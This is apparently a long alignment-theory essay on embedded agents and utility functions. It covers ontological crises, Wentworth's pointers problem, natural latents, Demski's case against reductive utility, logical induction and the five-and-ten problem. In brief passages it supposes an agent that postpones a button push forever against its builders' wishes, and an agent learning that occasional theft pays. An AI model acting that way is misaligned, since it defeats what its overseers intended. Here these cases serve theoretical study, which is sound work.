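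This gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working. In one of the paper's two examples, the agent has to predict a variable that may change at random every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. If the agent observes the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it takes control of its own observations, it can only guess, and averages 0.5. The incentive depends on the world being partly unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe. He also says he showed the effect only by example and did not prove it for a broad class of agents.

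The more serious limit concerns the matching. A designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility function directly, while one who knows nothing about it can't write even a specification. The physical world lies in between, and Hibbard expects designers to know enough about it to write specifications that match something. But he admits that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent either fails or keeps searching, and that the approach won't work in arbitrary environments. A specification could also match more than one thing. He leaves out the details of the matching and assumes that the agent has algorithms for it.

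This assumption is probably reasonable for a lamp or a named patient. It is much less reasonable for "what people want", because finding the thing in the model that corresponds to those words is most of what value learning is supposed to do. What people want may also keep changing. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent's model of the world may converge on the truth under certain conditions, but that it would be odd to expect a function for human values to converge too, since humanity keeps evolving. The book treats changing utility functions as a natural part of how one defines an agent.

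### Values that refer to someone else's model

Value learning involves at least two models, the person's and the AI system's, and Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes the difficulty this creates. A latent variable is something a model infers but never observes directly. A tree is a latent variable because the eye receives only light. Another person's happiness is one too, as are most of the things people value. People want the thing itself, not just their estimate of it, so an AI that tricks someone into believing her friends are happy hasn't given her what she wants.

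But latent variables exist in somebody's model and may not correspond to anything outside it. Suppose a man wants ghosts to be happy. He doesn't want merely to believe that they are happy. If ghosts don't exist, it isn't clear what an AI should do for him or what would count as success.

The AI may not avoid the problem by asking people what they prefer. Suppose it shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She doesn't mark down a world where a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures don't show, but she does mark down one where the pictures include mass graves on the news. The AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. If it asks her to rank its possible actions instead, she has to predict their consequences, and some of those may have no place in her model of the world, just as genetic engineering would have had none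 in a premodern thinker's.

Wentworth sums this up as a dilemma. If the AI uses the person's model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own, the variables the person cares about may not be defined in it.

Some readers replied that systems trained on human language already understand what people mean by "happy" or "butter". In the discussion, Wentworth accepted that an AI might have an internal variable for the right concept, but said the designers would still have to find that variable, or refer to it in some other way, to make it the AI's goal. That seems right, but it is a narrower problem than the one about ghosts, where there may be no right variable to find.

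The person in Wentworth's setup maximises expected utility and, like Alexei, stands outside the world. So the pointers problem can't be a reason to think that people lack utility functions, and it would exist even if nobody were embedded in the world. Allowing gaps in the person's preferences wouldn't solve it, because if she is modelled as a committee with several utility functions, each member has the same problem.

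The setup also shows that an agent smaller than its world can have a utility function that depends on the whole world without storing all of it. The person's model works out details only when she needs them, much as a short program can define an infinite list and calculate only the entries requested. She can therefore care about people she will never meet or think about. When she chooses between the bus and the bicycle, the happiness of a stranger on another continent is the same either way, so it cancels out and she never has to estimate it.

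### Keeping the goal in coarse terms

Demski and Garrabrant write in their survey that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. This is an advantage, because physicists can completely change their account of what chairs are made of without anyone having to reconsider whether they value chairs. On this view, the temperature-loving agent's mistake was to define temperature by atoms. But Demski and Garrabrant also want to know what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes. Ghosts are an example of this, and "helpfulness" may be another.

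Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, turned the idea into a proposal in the discussion of Demski's post against reductive utility. She read Demski as arguing that an embedded agent with an explicit utility function would have to define it on the microscopic state of the universe, which it doesn't initially know. She replied that the function could stay defined in whatever terms its owner uses while the agent learns a finer-grained model of the world.

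The robot's coarse model would include a lamp that is on or off, and would leave open most of what makes it change. The robot can consider any number of finer hypotheses about wires or electrons, but each must come with a rule for which of its detailed states count as "on". A detailed state has the same utility as the coarse state it belongs to. De Blanc's agent has to search for a map after its model has changed, whereas Kosoy's never considers a hypothesis that lacks one. To keep the coarse model open enough, Kosoy gives it a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. She and others developed this idea much further in work discussed later.

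The drawback is that the agent can only ever understand the world in ways that fit its coarse model. That seems acceptable if the model is flexible. Kosoy says that if she cares about people, her utility function comes with a model of what a person is, with many free parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary. Similarly, a model that allowed for there being no ghosts would still work if there were none. It is a bigger problem if the coarse model is badly wrong.

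One of Demski's two main objections was that such an agent might be paralysed by fear. If its coarse model doesn't constrain the microscopic world, then for all the agent knows, any unusual experiment could destroy everything. Kosoy answered that only the coarse model is this unconstrained, and that the hypotheses the agent reasons with fill in the details and can be as definite as anyone likes. Demski accepted this.

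Demski's other objection was that people don't have a single coarse model. Someone might think about a party partly as an economist, in terms of individuals and what each enjoys, and partly as a hippie, in terms of good and bad energy. Reconciling the values in the two descriptions takes philosophical work, and he saw no reason to assume the work ever finishes. Kosoy replied that this confuses ideal agents with human beings. She would treat human preferences as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change, just as it learns any other fact about people.

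Kosoy's reply shows that an agent can have a utility function without defining it on microphysics, but it is less reassuring about value learning. If the AI has to learn how someone's preferences shift when she changes how she describes a party, it needs a utility function in her current terms, and it also has to know which terms she would use next and whether she would approve of the change.

### Translating concepts between models

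These proposals all depend on finding a correspondence between two models, but some recent formal work on AI safety assumes one from the start. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies an increasingly powerful agent whose value function is an imperfect copy of the human one. Both functions take the same fixed set of world states as input, so the agent and the humans already share an ontology. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), by contrast, argues that people and AI systems have to align their representations of the situation before anyone can compare their values. According to the paper, current methods such as training on human feedback work in settings where the representations already agree, though no one has checked that they do.

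Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such agreement is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of measurements but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two sets have in common, so that once the agent knows its value, the first set gives no further information about the second. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whichever variable he uses.

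According to the theorem, Alice can be sure of this if and only if her variable can also be worked out from either set of measurements alone. The condition is necessary because Bob is free to use the first set of measurements itself as his variable, since that set trivially accounts for everything the two sets share. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so her variable must be recoverable from the first set, and by the same reasoning from the second. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

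The main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other. De Blanc's agent cared about temperature. If it had valued temperature as a pattern found throughout the gas, its goal would have had a good chance of surviving the change to quantum physics.

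Many human values may not meet the theorem's conditions. Someone's happiness might show in her face, her voice and her diary, and if each of these were enough to reveal it, the theorem would suggest that an AI's model must contain it in some form. But if she smiles when she's unhappy, her face no longer reveals how she feels, and the guarantee fails. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that variables meeting their conditions don't always exist. The theorem also assumes that the two agents agree about the measurements, but a new theory often replaces an old one because it predicts something different. Still, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that different neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations. Both suggest that minds in the same world tend to pick out the same things, even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

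Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the concepts of the person giving feedback. They treat her ontology as a finite list of features, with a number for how strongly each feature is present in a given course of events. The value of a course of events is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature. They also model her beliefs, because her feedback depends on them. In a well-known experiment, people watching a video sometimes rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. With an accurate model of their beliefs, a system could infer that they value grasping rather than hands in front of balls.

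Nobody has a full list of a person's features, but Lang and Forré prove that a substitute list will sometimes do. It must be possible to write each of her features as a weighted sum of the substitutes, in a way consistent with her beliefs, and the situations she judges must be varied enough to separate the features from one another. They suggest finding the substitutes inside large AI models, using existing methods for extracting human-readable features. They call this suggestion preliminary, and the paper is theoretical. It also assumes that her list of features stays fixed, so it doesn't cover the case in which she has an ontological crisis herself.

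Translation between AI systems is further along. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes methods that learn a shared internal representation for different models without retraining any of them. These methods make it more plausible that an AI could carry its goals over to a successor. They help less with value learning, because researchers can read the internal states of AI systems but not those of a person.

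### How much has to change

This test doesn't require an agent to stop assigning numbers to outcomes or averaging them. De Blanc, Hibbard and Kosoy all end up with a utility function, but they change what it is defined over, which is the smallest of the five degrees of change. The person in Wentworth's problem had a utility function all along. Demski wants to go further and assign values to events, for reasons that have more to do with what an agent can compute.

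The support for this conclusion comes almost entirely from agents that are only partly embedded. De Blanc's agent has fixed sensors and motors, Hibbard's has fixed actions and observations, and Wentworth's has an explicit boundary around it. The ranked states could include the inside of the AI, which a reader asked Armstrong about, as long as the AI's model describes the AI's own hardware. Hibbard thought such a model would be useful, but his framework doesn't contain one. If an embedded agent replaced its camera, De Blanc's method would have no common set of readings for comparing the old and new models. Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to work without fixed inputs and outputs.

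The agent also needs a rule for extending its utility function to states nobody had thought of, which the function itself can't provide. Demski argued, in reply to Wentworth, that this rule shouldn't come from outside. He argued that people have plenty of experience of valuing things that turned out not to exist, and that an AI should learn how they would want to handle such cases. But they may not have a settled view. A woman who stops believing in her ancestors' ghosts after a lifetime of trying to keep them happy might start looking after the ancestors' graves or their living descendants, or stop altogether. If she has a gap in her preferences here, an AI that reinterpreted her old wish in one of these ways would be making the decision for her.

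## Testing whether the function can be computed, and valuing events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that requiring a utility function to be computable, meaning that some computer program could calculate it, excludes preferences an agent might sensibly have. He also argues that the agent can do without this requirement by valuing events instead of worlds. The requirement seems reasonable because an embedded agent, even after settling which worlds its utility function ranks, has only a finite brain or processor to calculate their utilities.

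### What reductive utility requires

Demski's target is reductive utility, which combines three claims:

1. An agent's beliefs are about the possible physical configurations of the universe, more or less. Each configuration is a world.
2. A rational agent's preferences take the form of a utility function from worlds to real numbers.
3. A computer program could calculate that function.

According to the first claim, a complete description of a world is a list of statements about its most basic parts, such as where each particle is. No statement on the list follows from the others, and together they determine everything else about the world. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this kind of perspective the "view from nowhere".

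The second claim means that anyone who knew the whole list would know how good the world was. If there are moral facts, they must follow from the physical ones. And if the commuter cares about beauty in a universe made of quarks, her utility function has to include something that detects beauty in arrangements of quarks.

The third claim needs a definition of "compute", because a description of a world may be infinitely long. A program computes the function if, given any world and any margin of error, it eventually stops and prints a number within that margin of the world's utility.

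One reason to require that a utility function be computable is that an agent has to use its utilities to make decisions. A reader of the post objected that people constantly pursue things they can't evaluate. A general can't calculate the chance of winning a war from everything she knows, but she can tell that some moves improve it. Demski replied that such shortcuts have to come from somewhere. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned to judge unfinished positions from finished games, whose results are easy to score. So one could still think that utility has to be computable for complete worlds, even if the agent rarely computes it.

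Demski had heard people defend reductive utility only in conversation, and he admitted that he might be attacking a straw man. Several commenters thought he was. One pointed out that the "possible worlds" of probability theory are the possible outcomes of whatever someone is reasoning about, such as the heads and tails of a coin toss, and needn't be whole universes.

### A button that can always wait

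A program that stops has read only a finite part of the world's description, so the part it hasn't read must make almost no difference to the utility. This property, called continuity, means that if two worlds agree for long enough, their utilities must be close.

Many utility functions pass this test. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on day 1, 5 for day 2, 2.5 for day 3 and so on, and 0 for never pushing it. If a program reads ten days without a push, the utility must be below 0.01, so the program can stop and print 0.

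Demski's example differs only slightly. The agent gets 10 if it ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a program could compute this function, and we give it the string of endless zeros and a margin of error of 1. It has to stop and print a number between −11 and −9. Say it has read only the first thousand digits by then. If we give it a string whose only 1 is in place 1,001, it reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the utility of this world is 10. So no program can compute the function.

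The button comes from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent never pushes a button because each day it is content to leave it until tomorrow. Some ordinary wishes have the same form, so they would also be lost if a defender of reductive utility excluded such preferences, as she might like to. For example, if someone wants humanity never to die out, no finite stretch of history can confirm that her wish has come true. A program could compute her utility if she settled for humanity lasting a trillion years, but that would change what she wants.

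In Demski's alternative, the agent estimates how good its prospects are and revises the estimate as time passes. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and 2^−(*n*+1) to day *n*. Its expected utility at the start is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10) = 0. If day 1 passes without a push, the agent drops that day's 1/4. The remaining 1/4 for a later push and 1/2 for no push rescale to 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected utility falls to 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × (−10), or about −3.3.

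| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

After *n* days the probability is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is easy to calculate even though no program can compute the utility of every world. An agent choosing for itself would push the button at once, since that makes the 10 certain. Demski uses the example to show that revising an expected utility can be easy when the utility function isn't computable. He doesn't claim that this solves the procrastination paradox, and he accepts that the revisions could become extremely difficult with more complicated beliefs.

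### Giving values to events

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a theory for this way of valuing things, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized it in the 1960s. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) introduced it to economists.

The theory starts with a Boolean algebra of events, such as "I cycle" or "it rains". This means that if the collection contains A and B, it also contains "not A" and "A or B", and therefore "A and B". The agent ranks every event in it except the impossible one. Bolker also assumes that any event divides into more specific ones. A complete world would be an event too specific to divide, so the algebra contains none. Broome still thinks of events as sets of possible worlds, but Demski stresses that we need not assume there are worlds at all.

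The value of an event is its desirability. If A and B can't both happen, then

$$\mathrm{des}(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A) + P(B)\,\mathrm{des}(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose the commuter hasn't decided how to travel. She gives a probability of 0.3 to cycling and arriving dry, which has a desirability of 10, and 0.2 to cycling and arriving wet, which has a desirability of 3. The desirability of "I cycle" is (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.5 = 7.2, the same as when she had a utility function over outcomes. But the 10 is now an average too. "I cycle and arrive dry" divides into cases where her morning meeting goes ahead and cases where her boss has cancelled it, and each of those divides again. Broome argues that this is realistic, because how much anyone wants a thing always depends on what she thinks it will lead to.

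Bolker proved that a ranking of events has this form if it is complete, transitive, and continuous in a technical sense, and if it also satisfies an averaging condition. Under that condition, if A and B can't both happen and the agent prefers one to the other, "A or B" ranks between them.

The last condition, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two events are equally likely. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better than both. "A or C" is then as good as "B or C" only if A and B are equally likely, because combining C with the likelier one would lower the value more. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever event is used as C. Broome admits that it is hard to see why anyone should accept this condition without already accepting the theory it supports, though he thinks a rival axiom of Savage's has the same weakness.

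The averaging condition is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Independence applies to gambles at any odds, including impossible ones in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory uses only the probabilities the agent already gives to events. That suits an embedded agent, which can't step outside the world to change what causes what. But like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, it assumes completeness, so it doesn't fit an agent with gaps in its preferences.

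### Belief and desire partly mixed together

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities stay the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. Desirabilities are much less fixed, and the probabilities can change along with them. If we set the desirability of a certainty to 0, then for suitable numbers *c* we can replace the agent's probabilities and desirabilities with

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(A)], \qquad \mathrm{des}'(A) = \frac{\mathrm{des}(A)}{1 + c\,\mathrm{des}(A)}$$

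and every event keeps its place in the ranking.

For example, suppose the commuter assigns arriving dry a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of 1, and arriving wet a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of −1. Setting *c* to 1/2 changes the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4 and the desirabilities to 2/3 and −2. (This works as long as no more specific event is as bad as −2.) In the first description, she thinks she is as likely to get wet as to stay dry, and dislikes getting wet as much as she likes staying dry. In the second, she expects to stay dry, and dislikes getting wet three times as much as she likes staying dry. Her preferences between events are the same in both cases, so a system for learning what she values would need other evidence to tell the two descriptions apart.

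Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, attributes this looseness to the lack of gambles in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. Other theories separate belief from desire by using people's rankings of prospects at arbitrary odds. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the probabilities are fixed only if there is no limit to how good or how bad events can be, because the only permissible *c* is then 0. Broome finds it unclear what preferences would meet this condition.

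Broome also warns against using the theory to make decisions. Suppose you and a twin who thinks just as you do must each choose whether to be nice or nasty. You are better off being nasty whatever she does, but you both do better if you are both nice than if you are both nasty. Learning that you were about to be nice would be good news, because she would probably be nice too, so being nice has the higher desirability. Most people think being nice would still be a mistake, since your choice doesn't affect hers. Broome therefore treats desirability as a measure of how good an event would be and leaves open how an agent should choose.

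### Prices for statements nobody has proved

An agent that satisfies the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms must have perfectly coherent beliefs, which no embedded agent can have. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real agents have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things they already believe. The agent with the button may have it too, since its program might determine whether it will ever push the button, but the agent may not have had time to work out the answer.

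For this reason Demski prefers a version of his view based on logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds this theory on an analogy with a stock market, in which the reasoner sets a price for a share in every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. The reasoner must buy and sell at these prices while a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited.

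For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9, which is the most she can lose. From day 10 she makes 50 cents on every share she buys forever.

The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with limited computing power can exploit it. The time a trader takes to work out each day's trades can't exceed some fixed power of the number of days so far. The usual Dutch book standard forbids every set of bets that guarantees a loss, even if nobody could find that set without first settling a famous conjecture. Logical induction allows the reasoner to make mistakes as long as they don't lead to unlimited losses to traders within this computing limit.

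A real computer can meet this weaker standard. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, gives the main theorem, that for any process of deduction some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. The prices obey the laws of probability only in the limit.

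The theory also covers statements about the reasoner itself, which an embedded agent can't avoid. One example is a statement that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy, but if it is 60 cents, the statement is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so at some price in between, a trader neither buys nor sells.

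Demski proposes to treat utility as a logically uncertain variable, a quantity that is defined but whose value the reasoner may never work out. The market prices statements about it. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and shares in the statements that it is above 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 cost 90, 70, 40 and 20 cents. The average price, 55 cents, gives a rough estimate of 0.55 for expected utility. The agent then doesn't need a utility function, because it can update the prices in any way it likes as long as traders can't exploit them.

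One reader asked how a market could determine the value of an event, since a value, unlike a theorem, may have no correct answer. Demski replied that the agent could receive rewards over time, each paying out a little on the shares. Even without payouts, the shares would settle at some price, as collector's items do, and trading would gradually make the prices more consistent with each other.

Demski points out a serious problem with this version. Suppose the agent gains a little from each day's delay in pushing the button. It could go on believing that it will push eventually, and delay forever. Nobody could profit by betting against that belief, because no single day's delay proves it false. Demski notes that logical induction doesn't guarantee true beliefs about questions of this kind. He regards the result as an alignment problem, because the people who built such a system might strongly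 object to what it did. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm wastes computing power, may take extremely long to reach good prices, and isn't a method for making decisions.

### A button pushed by a random program

In her review of Demski's post, Kosoy accepts that ontological crises are a real problem but finds the rest of his case weak. She objects that he doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events or how its desirabilities should change when it observes something, and that he doesn't prove that an agent built this way would do well. She thinks he expects logical induction to supply all this but hasn't shown that it can. She seems right, because logical induction offers a language and a way of revising beliefs but has no theory of action, and the post leaves the technical details for later. She also says that her own theory, infra-Bayesian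 physicalism, deals with ontological crises and keeps the utility function.

Her most precise objection is about computability. Suppose that before the first day someone picks a computer program at random, tossing a coin for each bit, and that the button goes down on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days by running short programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program ever stops. No program can compute this number, which is known as Chaitin's constant.

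To see why, imagine we knew the first ten binary digits of the constant. We could run every program side by side, adding up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total reached those ten digits. A ten-bit program has a probability of 1/1,024, so if one stopped after that, it would take the total above the constant, which is impossible. Every ten-bit program still running would therefore run for ever. With enough digits we could do this for programs of any length, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs stop.

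If we call the constant *C*, the agent's expected utility at the start is 10*C* − 10(1 − *C*), or 20*C* − 10, which the agent can't compute either. Valuing events therefore doesn't guarantee that the values are computable. Demski's own example worked because the agent began with a definite probability of never pushing the button.

A logical inductor would still put a price on the button's going down, although the price might never approach *C*. To allow for that, the agent has to give up a rule called countable additivity, under which the probability that the button ever goes down must equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. In the discussion, Demski called this rule the root of the computational difficulty. An agent can't enforce it by adjusting finitely many beliefs, and he said that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory doesn't demand it. (Bolker's theorem does assume that the algebra contains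 "or" statements of infinite length, so it isn't a theory of finite reasoners either.)

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, when researchers still don't fully understand agents with computable ones. Functions that break continuity can also leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose pushing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n* and never pushing it is worth −10. Each day is then slightly better than the one before, so no day is best. Demski answered that an agent could aim to keep its losses small instead of seeking the best plan. He wants the theory to allow every preference that nobody can exploit, in case some human preferences are of this kind, but he admitted he hadn't tested the idea. Kosoy's advice is probably sound for choosing research problems, but it doesn't show that no one has such preferences. The person who wants humanity never to die out seems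 to have one.

### Whether a function on worlds is just as general

One commenter found the Jeffrey-Bolker theory reasonable but denied that there was any case against utility functions. They argued that if the agent cares only about whether it ever pushes the button, its utility function needs just two possible inputs, "pushed" and "never pushed", and any program can compute that. The hard part is finding the probability of each, which the Jeffrey-Bolker theory also requires.

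Demski replied that the agent sees the world one day at a time, so its worlds have to include what it sees each day. We could add a digit to the front of each string, 1 if the agent ever pushes the button and 0 if it doesn't, so that a program would need to read only that digit. But the new format includes a string that starts with 1 and continues with zeros forever, which describes no possible world, and no program could reliably detect the mistake. Demski also said that a function with two inputs was no longer the kind he was attacking, because it doesn't take whole worlds as input. Both he and the commenter seem to be right, since the commenter's function is a good utility function but isn't reductive.

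Other readers suggested that an agent can safely ignore rare cases its program gets wrong, which weakens Demski's argument further. Say a program reads the first 20 days and prints 10 if it finds a push and −10 if it doesn't. It is wrong only if the first push comes after day 20, which has a probability of less than one in two million in Demski's example. The agent can make the risk as small as it likes by reading further. So the button rules out a utility function only if a program has to be right about every world, however improbable. This method fails for Kosoy's random program because the agent can't work out how far it would need to read, but valuing events fails there too.

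That leaves the general question of whether an agent that values events must have an underlying utility function on worlds. The other direction is easy, because an agent with a utility function on worlds and a probability for each world can calculate the desirability of an event by averaging.

Bolker's theorem derives desirability from two quantities, an event's probability and that probability multiplied by the event's desirability. If events are sets of worlds and both quantities are countably additive, the Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees a function on worlds whose averages over events are the agent's desirabilities. In this case the commenter is right that a utility function always exists.

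But the agent may not be able to find this function even though it exists. *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative* (2011) proves that no single algorithm can compute the function from every such pair of quantities, though it may be easy to compute for a particular agent. This fits Demski's suspicion, which he said he hadn't shown in detail, that more agents have computable values for events than have computable utilities for worlds.

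### What Demski gives up

Demski agreed in the discussion that he hadn't made much of a case against utility functions and had only described a possibly more useful alternative to one view that includes them. In a later comment he explained that he had wanted to make three separate points: beliefs can apply directly to events, utilities can too, and if utilities do, it is less strange for the underlying function on worlds to be uncomputable. He had combined the three by building computability into reductive utility, which he called setting up "a false dichotomy for illustration". A reader can therefore accept values for events and still agree with Kosoy that uncomputable preferences aren't worth the trouble.

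An agent with Jeffrey-Bolker preferences gives up only the utility function on complete worlds, which is the third of the five degrees of change. The version based on logical induction goes further. The agent's numbers may be slightly inconsistent at any moment, and it can revise them by thinking alone, so it never has a finished utility function, even on events.

The argument from computability also has less to do with embeddedness than it first appears. Alexei sits outside his video game, but if his brain is an ordinary one, he couldn't compute the utility of every way the button might go either. Emmy also can't store a complete description of a world, which any program that computed her utility function would need as input. That is a better reason for her to work with events, and it applies whether or not the function is computable. Demski conceded that with realistic limits on computing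 power, both approaches become implausible if they involve infinitely large representations, though he still thought that short descriptions of events were closer to what such an agent could use. A utility function on worlds may correctly describe what Emmy wants, but she can't make her decisions by calculating it.

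## Testing the rule for choosing: counterfactuals and missing hypotheses

Suppose Emmy, the agent inside her own world, has a utility function that survives every change in her model, and that she can always work out its value. To choose with it, she still needs two things that Alexei has from the start: knowledge of what would happen if she took each available action, including those she won't take, and a list of hypotheses about the world that isn't hopelessly wrong.

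### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to introduce the difficulty. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It should obviously take the $10.

But the agent is part of the world, so if it knows enough about itself it can predict its own choice. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. The usual way to evaluate taking the $10 is to consider only the cases in which it does so, and ask how likely each result is among them. The probability that it gets ten dollars, given that it takes the ten, is then

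$$P(\text{gets ten} \mid \text{takes ten}) = \frac{P(\text{gets ten and takes ten})}{P(\text{takes ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. Valuing events instead of worlds doesn't help. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory measures the desirability of an action by the same kind of average, so it has no number for an action the agent has ruled out.

An agent that reasons by proof doesn't have to divide by anything, but it can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and gets whichever it takes. The agent knows its own program and the program that runs its world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

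If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The argument then runs as follows:

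1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent will find it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will then take the $5.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

The agent can go through these steps itself, so it can prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S, and it takes the $5.

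The utility function works correctly here. It ranks $10 above $5 and is easy to compute. S is true of an agent that takes the $5, so the agent hasn't proved anything false. Its mistake is to use S as a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if it did something it won't do.

Thinking for longer doesn't correct the error. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that tries short proofs first and acts on the first one that compares the two bills. It takes the $10 in this simple world. But if the world were a more complicated program with the same payoffs, a legitimate proof would get longer while a proof like that of S would hardly change, so the agent would find the bad one first.

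### Being unsure of your own choice

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty about what it will do, which any real agent presumably has, makes an agent's calculation possible but not sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it asks what to expect given that it goes right, it concludes that it has probably gone insane and that bad consequences would follow. So it keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better.

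The agent could instead force itself to try each action occasionally at random, which is called epsilon-exploration. If it can't predict when it will do this, and it faces similar choices often enough, it will eventually learn what a $10 bill is worth. This helps in many cases, but it only shows the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or dismisses it as a glitch. The agent might conclude from such thefts that stealing is profitable, but if its policy were to steal, nobody would hire it.

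The right answer to all these problems is easy to see from the outside. Demski and Garrabrant suggest this is because we have already divided the problem into an agent and everything else, and can imagine putting a different agent in the gap. Those steps are most of what solving the problem requires, and Emmy has to do them from the inside. People manage to take the $10, but no one has explained how in a way that would let us build the same ability into a formal agent.

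### Choosing a plan before seeing the card

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, changes what the agent chooses. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at predicting Alice.

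If Alice gets a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar every time she has one, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. An agent that looks at its low card and then maximises expected utility will show it. An updateless agent with the same utility function does whatever it would have committed to before seeing the card, so it keeps the card hidden.

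Dai kept the utility function but defined it over what programs do. The agent thinks of the world as one or more programs, some of which may contain its own program, and its utility function assigns a number to each way those programs could all run. To evaluate a response, the agent works out how the programs would run if its own program gave that response. Emmy then doesn't have to decide which of two identical robots is her, because she is choosing what their shared program does. This change, the smallest of the five degrees, gives the utility function a new domain but keeps the numbers. A value-learning system would have to translate people's wishes into facts about programs, which is again the problem of matching ontologies.

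The theory includes no method for evaluating the action the agent won't take. Which bill a program takes is a mathematical fact, so if it takes the $5, supposing that it took the $10 is still supposing something impossible. Demski and Garrabrant add that the earlier self has to foresee every situation, but an embedded agent will meet possibilities it had never considered. There are also far more plans than actions. Two actions and 20 possible observations give 2²⁰ plans, or about a million, and the earlier self has to choose among them with less information.

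### When the true world isn't on the list

Even with perfect counterfactuals, an agent needs probabilities. The usual guarantees about Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Emmy can't count on this, because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of herself, which would be too large for her to hold in her head.

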